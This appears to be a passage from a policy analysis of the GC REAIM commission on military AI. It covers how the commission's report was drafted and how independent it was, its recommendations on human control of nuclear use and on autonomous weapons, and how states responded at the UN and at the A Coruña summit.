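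Conn, Assaad and Catherine Tessier proposed a way to assess AI-enabled capabilities in weapons. The report cites their note in its warning that some AI designs make malfunctions very hard or impossible to trace.

The drafters knew the notes they cited, but some of the ideas may have come up first in meetings. The report's most important borrowing, a nine-stage model of a system's life from first concept to retirement, came from outside the series. A research group at the standards association of the IEEE, an engineers' organisation, developed it. HCSS listed both Conn and Ingvild Bode under that association, so the experts may have had more influence through their other work than through the notes.

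### How members wrote about what they disagreed on

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI and international security, which led to a report by the Secretary-General. The Commission's 2025 submission to him is the best public evidence of how it handled disagreement. According to GC REAIM, Chengeta wrote the first draft, and other Commissioners, experts and the secretariat edited it and added ideas. Because the members were still debating, they left out concrete proposals and presented the paper as some of the views among them. They changed the attribution from point to point:

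| Wording | Point |
|---|---|
| "GC REAIM reiterates" | Existing law is a solid foundation for regulating AI |
| "A number of Commissioners and Experts have emphasised" | Bringing AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons is a red line |
| "there are views that" | Some AI systems can create gaps in accountability if rules are unclear |
| "Commissioners and Experts have discussed ideas such as" | An agreement on incidents between autonomous systems; a body to guide testing |

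The Commissioners initially disagreed about AI in nuclear command but later reached agreement. AI might process warning data faster and give leaders more time to decide, but it might also mislead them or make an opponent fear a sudden first strike. Banning it from the whole command system would rule out the benefit along with the danger. In the final report, the Commissioners made the narrower demand that humans keep control of the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, which a member who saw some value in AI for early warning could accept.

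The dispute over accountability is partly about the consequences of saying that there is an "accountability gap". One argument is that when a learning system makes an error that nobody intended or foresaw, it can be hard to find a person to hold liable. The other is that states and commanders are accountable for the weapons they use, and talk of a gap may give them an excuse. The final report leans towards the second argument, and follows a draft text from the GGE LAWS in holding that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

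In the submission, the members also made strong claims on opposing sides without attributing them to any group. They wrote that advanced military AI in the hands of responsible actors may deter aggression, and that swarms of anti-personnel weapons risk becoming a new kind of weapon of mass destruction, a claim close to Russell's argument. They presented both as possibilities, so neither claim committed anyone to a policy. The submission contains no call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

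This was a fair way to report a debate in progress, and it protected individual members, some of whom worked for governments. But "a number of" could mean three people or thirty, so the UN could not tell whether a minority of members or nearly all of them supported the nuclear red line.

### How independent the work was

The Commission says its report reflects the "independent judgement and deliberations" of the Chair and Commissioners, but governments were involved at almost every stage. The Dutch foreign ministry founded the Commission and chose its secretariat, and both it and the Dutch defence ministry commented on the report. Britain's Foreign Office paid for the policy notes, supported the meetings in Edinburgh and Abu Dhabi, and also commented on the report. Yun thanked the Dutch and South Korean governments for their "unwavering support".

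It is hard to tell how much money each funder gave, because the report lists Brookings, the Canadian centre, the Seoul academy, the South African research unit, Edinburgh Law School, TRENDS, the British Foreign Office and HCSS together as having been involved in or having supported the activities. That could include large grants or help in kind, such as lending a meeting room.

The policy notes have the better claim to independence. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), a note released at the Abu Dhabi meeting, carries the series' standard notice that Britain funded the notes but the experts had "full discretion over the topics". This is believable because Mun-eon Park, for instance, wrote about when the law could restrict autonomous weapons, and Boulanin urged caution about generative AI. Neither is an obvious choice for a government seeking support for its weapons programmes. But the Commission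 did not adopt the notes as its own views, so the experts' freedom is little evidence that the report was independent.

The main evidence that the report was independent is the Commission's own word. It was reasonable for ministries to comment, since officials can point out where advice would fail in practice, and the Commission chose to publish the names of those who commented. The comments may also have softened the text, but checking this would require comparing the drafts from before and after each round, and neither the drafts nor the comments appear to be public. Subtle influence seems more likely than outright interference, since the Dutch government had a say in who joined the Commission and knew in advance what the members were going to publish.

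There is equally little on record about how far the members agreed. The report lists the Chair and all 17 Commissioners without a reservation beside any name, and there is no public account of a vote. Everyone may have been content, or some may have accepted wording they disliked to get a joint text. It is also unclear whether the silent procedure applied to the Commissioners as well as to outsiders. If it did, a Commissioner who disliked a passage had to object by a summer deadline, and silence counted as agreement.

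## What the Commission delivered and what states did with it

The main idea of the 61-page *Responsible by Design* is that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into an AI system from the earliest stage of development and maintain it until they retire the system. GC REAIM called this "responsibility by design" and applied it to the organisations around the system too. An army that buys a well-tested targeting aid but gives its officers no time to question the output would fall short.

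The Commission described four techniques for putting this into practice. In the first, inspired by aviation safety, designers fix moral limits in advance and the system cannot act outside them. The second gives operators "defeaters", signals or outside evidence that let them question or override an output. In the third, the system flags "hard choices", in which no option is clearly better, and leaves them to a person. In the fourth, people set the goals and make the morally significant decisions. The Commission gave no evidence of how well any of these techniques works in the field.

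### Principles, recommendations and guidance

The report has three guiding principles. Military AI must comply with international law and be guided by widely shared ethical principles. Its makers and users must follow structured design and testing processes throughout its life, so that human operators keep ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions. Institutions must give the people involved the training and understandable systems they need to make informed decisions.

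From these, the Commission derived five core recommendations:

1. Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law.
2. Agree, "at a legally binding level", that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, backed by training and rigorous testing.
4. Establish a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society, with a yearly REAIM meeting as the starting point.
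5. Develop a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help states build capacity.

GC REAIM's guidance for particular groups is more concrete. It advised armed forces to record what a commander intends a system to do, and to update their rules of engagement and standard procedures to separate intended from unintended uses. It also advised them to make sure that a system alerts its operator when it meets an unexpected threat to the lives of protected persons, such as civilians, and that operators have a secure way to report misuse.

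The Commission wanted companies to build safeguards against unlawful reuse into their products and to help governments track military reuse of civilian AI. It also wanted companies to involve eventual users early and to measure whether error rates differ between protected groups.

The Commission said states should publish national strategies and testing standards, and negotiate a legally binding agreement on military AI incidents. Its model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their ships and aircraft behaved near each other. The Commission thought that agreement worked because it dealt with one specific route to a war that neither side wanted. The AI incidents agreement is one of only two new binding commitments proposed in the report, but the Commission left it out of the core recommendations.

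### How the report answers its three questions

The Commission's remit contained three questions, on the meaning of responsible military AI, the stages of a system's life and the mechanisms of governance. It answered the question about stages best.

GC REAIM observed that existing lists of principles largely share the same names but differ in meaning and scope. It then added three principles of its own and did little to map the differences. Its most useful clarification was to separate legal responsibility from moral responsibility, and the duty to prevent harm from the duty to answer for it afterwards. But it did not define the "critical decisions" that must stay with people. It is also unclear why ultimate responsibility should lie with "human operators", since an operator with seconds to judge a recommendation cannot repair a fault in the training data. The Commission knew this, since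 it wanted developers to address risks early rather than leave them to end users, and its analysis spread responsibility across states, commanders, operators and companies.

The Commission described a system's life cycle by combining the IEEE group's nine-stage model with five continuous activities: legal and ethical evaluation, documentation of responsibility, training, testing and risk assessment. For a program that recommends targets, officials would decide its purpose and limits before development. Developers would then check the training data, and lawyers would review the design. Buyers would test the program again, and officers would train on it before using it. Commanders would monitor its performance in operations, and the army would eventually decide whether to update, reuse or retire it. At each step someone would record the main decisions so that investigators could trace an error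 to the people responsible.

Much of this advice is ordinary practice for weapons, as the Commission repeatedly acknowledged. That makes it easy to accept, but also lets a defence ministry claim to follow it without changing much. The more demanding parts concern problems that AI makes worse. For example, systems that keep learning after deployment need more frequent testing. The Commission also thought that the legal reviews of new weapons required by Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions might not be enough, because industry now does so much of the development. It wanted states to use contracts to require companies to show early that they had reduced the risks.

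The Commission listed options for governance mechanisms, ranging from national strategies to a possible framework convention. It did not choose between that convention and a "soft law" framework of non-binding rules with a way to check progress. It said the permanent dialogue could be attached to an existing secretariat or to the UN, "as appropriate", but named no host, budget or timetable. In his foreword, Yun claimed only a "meaningful milestone" towards the final framework he had once predicted.

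### The nuclear recommendation

The recommendation on nuclear weapons contradicts itself, at least on a plain reading. Its heading calls for agreement "at a legally binding level", but in the explanation underneath, GC REAIM wrote that states should pursue the commitment "through either national policy declarations or an international agreement". A government can usually reword or withdraw a policy declaration when it likes. The two passages can be reconciled, because a state can legally bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to. The International Court of Justice held this in 1974 in a case about French nuclear tests. But the Commission did not make this argument, and governments rarely intend their policy declarations to be legally binding.

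The largest nuclear powers had already done what the Commission asked, if declarations are enough. In a footnote, it listed France, China, Russia, Britain and the United States as having committed themselves through national, bilateral or multilateral agreements. It cited a 2022 working paper by France, Britain and the United States, and a news report on the November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, neither of which is a Russian commitment. The footnote does not list the other nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

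A treaty would therefore add a good deal, because it could bring in the remaining states and would be harder for a new government to abandon. The argument for declarations is that they are quicker, and that countries would struggle to verify a treaty about how others make launch decisions. The drafters may have kept both options so that members who wanted a treaty and those who thought it unattainable could accept the same text, but this is a guess.

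### Autonomous weapons

The Commission neither called for a ban on autonomous weapons nor argued against one. In its guidance for states, militaries and industry (section 4.4), it asked for measures that would cover these weapons along with other systems, such as clear command responsibility and a shared database describing the risks and testing of particular weapons. It left red lines to the proposed dialogue and suggested formal mechanisms only "as and when" states agree on them. Elsewhere in the report, it proposed working groups on specific issues, including autonomous weapons, and further work with the UN and the ICRC.

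Both sides of the argument can find support in the Commission's analysis. It wrote that excluding people from critical roles, such as decisions on the use of force, would undermine ethical military conduct, and it noted growing support for a two-tier approach that would prohibit some uses and regulate others. But it also pointed out that more than 40 states have used naval defence systems that can detect and destroy incoming missiles by themselves, some since the 1980s, and that armed forces already have procedures for managing older weapons that work with little or no human oversight. The Commission restated the rule that weapons indiscriminate by nature are illegal, but this does not settle the argument because the rule applies with or without AI.

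Given its membership, the Commission probably could not have agreed on more, but it did not give governments the advice some wanted on whether to negotiate a ban.

### First reactions at the UN and in The Hague

Dutch prime minister Dick Schoof presented the report to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, the day it came out, according to a ministerial letter published by the Tweede Kamer. The UN's web page on a later GC REAIM event gives the publication date as 24 September. The Dutch date is probably more reliable for the presentation, since the ministers were describing their own prime minister's actions. The presentation did not commit the Assembly to anything.

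On 16 October, the Netherlands, members of the Commission and HCSS discussed the report at an event in New York alongside meetings of the Assembly's disarmament committee. In *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission* (2025), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that responsibility by design deserved more attention from diplomats. She welcomed the proposed permanent dialogue, which resembled a recommendation by the Secretary-General, and singled out the call for a binding instrument on nuclear weapons.

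Nakamitsu twice credited the Commission with more than it had recommended. She listed "prohibiting the use of AI to autonomously select and engage targets" among the report's red lines, but that red line comes from the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which the Commission had quoted in a survey of others' initiatives. She also said the report stressed the need to keep AI out of nuclear decision-making, when the Commission had asked only that people keep the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Yun had encouraged this broader reading by writing in his foreword of "redlines on AI involvement in nuclear decision-making".

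Two members also spoke at the GC REAIM event, according to the UN's summary. Horowitz supported a legally binding instrument on nuclear weapons and said the recommendations were practical and that all states should be able to support them. Giacomo Persi Paoli, one of the experts, emphasised how much states could do at home to reduce risks. Everyone named as a speaker came from the UN, the Dutch or South Korean government, or the Commission and its secretariat, so their praise is weak evidence of wider support.

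Nakamitsu encouraged the Commission, which had already closed, to make implementation its priority and said that the report's "real value will be measured by the actions it inspires".

In a letter dated 15 December 2025 and published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch defence and foreign ministers said they would discuss the recommendations with other countries over the following months. Meanwhile, the defence ministry would study how to carry out those meant for armed forces. The ministers did not say which recommendations they accepted, and they set no deadline.

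The Dutch parliament had asked the government a year earlier to keep leading the international dialogue and, if possible, to achieve international norms. The ministers replied that diverging geopolitical interests limited the prospects for such norms, and that the Netherlands must not fall behind in the competition for military AI. A government that wants both to promote norms and to keep up in military AI has reason to prefer guidance on responsible use to strict limits, and most of the Commission's report is guidance of that kind.

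### What states endorsed in A Coruña

The Commission had hoped that the third summit would turn the Blueprint for Action into a "Plan for Action". The summit, on 4 and 5 February 2026, produced Pathways to Action, another non-binding text. Victoria Waldersee wrote in the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. According to the version in Dawn, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day.

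The number of endorsements rose afterwards. RSIS counted 40 on 26 February, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), an undated list, names 45. The list includes neither the United States nor China, although China had endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 and the United States had endorsed both earlier texts. The total is well below the 61 endorsements the Dutch ministers reported for the Blueprint, or the 63 in the Commission's own count.

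The table compares the Commission's five core recommendations and its proposal for an incidents agreement with the text of Pathways to Action that REAIM published.

| What the Commission wanted | What states endorsed in Pathways to Action |
|---|---|
| Military AI anchored in ethics and international law | Compliance with applicable law; legal and ethical responsibility for states and individuals, not machines |
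| Binding agreement on human control over nuclear use | Nothing |
| National policies on human responsibility, training and testing | Training, testing, legal reviews and audit trails; a national focal point for responsible AI |
| Permanent dialogue | No permanent body; a call for future summit hosts to strengthen links with industry |
| Central expert network | Regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts |
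| Binding agreement on AI incidents | Voluntary confidence-building measures, including possible crisis-communication arrangements |

The endorsing states "take note" of the Commission's report and its recommendations, which in diplomatic usage signals neither approval nor disapproval. Other passages are better evidence of the Commission's influence. In the text REAIM published, the states invite governments, companies and others to develop a "responsible by design" approach. They also invite industry to address problems with human-machine interaction and user interfaces "proactively", which is close to the wording of the Commission's guidance for companies.

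Not all of the overlap came from the Commission, since the Blueprint had already dealt with traceability, reliability and human involvement. The new text also omits one of the Commission's more sceptical findings. GC REAIM had found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm, though it saw promise in other uses, such as locating civilians and delivering aid. The states wrote that military AI, properly applied, can improve the protection of civilians.

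In their commentary for RSIS, the researchers Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu judged that Pathways to Action broadly reflected the three guiding principles but only two of the five core recommendations, those on law and national policy. They suggested that the Commission's other ideas may not have appealed to states. They argued that nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals, and all of these states had voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. They also thought states were wary of the cost of a permanent dialogue and an expert network.

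Their count is fair for the core recommendations, though the hubs and directories are at least a decentralised version of the network. The count measures what states accepted and is little guide to whether the Commission's advice was good. RSIS also had a link to the Commission, since Raska, one of the Commission's experts, worked at RSIS.

Of the members' remarks in New York four months earlier, Persi Paoli's has proved more accurate than Horowitz's. Much of the report's guidance concerns what ministries and armed forces do at home, so they can follow it without any summit text. Horowitz was confident that all states should be able to support the recommendations, which was too optimistic about the nuclear one, even though the Commission had allowed for mere declarations. Three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan, are on the Spanish list, but the text they endorsed leaves the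 subject out.

### The permanent dialogue and the expert network

The Commission had wanted the permanent dialogue to start with a yearly REAIM meeting. At the summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that REAIM was "alive, growing stronger, and here to stay" (*Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, 2026). He did not propose a secretariat or a schedule. RSIS saw no sign of a summit in 2027 and thought that any fourth summit should focus on concrete safeguards instead of another outcome document.

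A 2025 UN resolution sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea called for three days of informal talks on military AI in Geneva, which the UN scheduled for June 2026. In the December letter printed by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch ministers said they expected these talks to set the direction of work on norms and of the follow-up to the Commission's recommendations. States could have used the talks to plan a permanent dialogue, but the letter, Brekelmans's speech and the RSIS commentary were all written too early to show whether they did.

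Brekelmans directly endorsed the expert network. He said that regulation "must be practical", given how much states' perspectives differ, and called for "a strong, multi-stakeholder network of expertise" that would build on the Commission's work and include industry, civil society, academia and international organisations as well as armed forces and ministries. But he named no host, funder or starting date for it. The Commission's proposal was more specific about the network's work, which would include keeping collections of testing standards and military AI policies, recording incidents, and running a system in which states assess themselves and review each other.

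UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, would be a natural host for the network because it already did some related work and Persi Paoli headed its security and technology programme. It reported that it had advised successive summit hosts and led sessions in A Coruña on putting principles into practice (UNIDIR, 2026).

HCSS also stayed connected to the summits after the Commission closed. It reported that commissioners and experts contributed to key sessions in A Coruña, and still described itself in the present tense as the Commission's secretariat. This was probably standard text that nobody had updated, since HCSS uses the past tense for its role elsewhere. The former members could still promote their recommendations, but any follow-up depended on governments.
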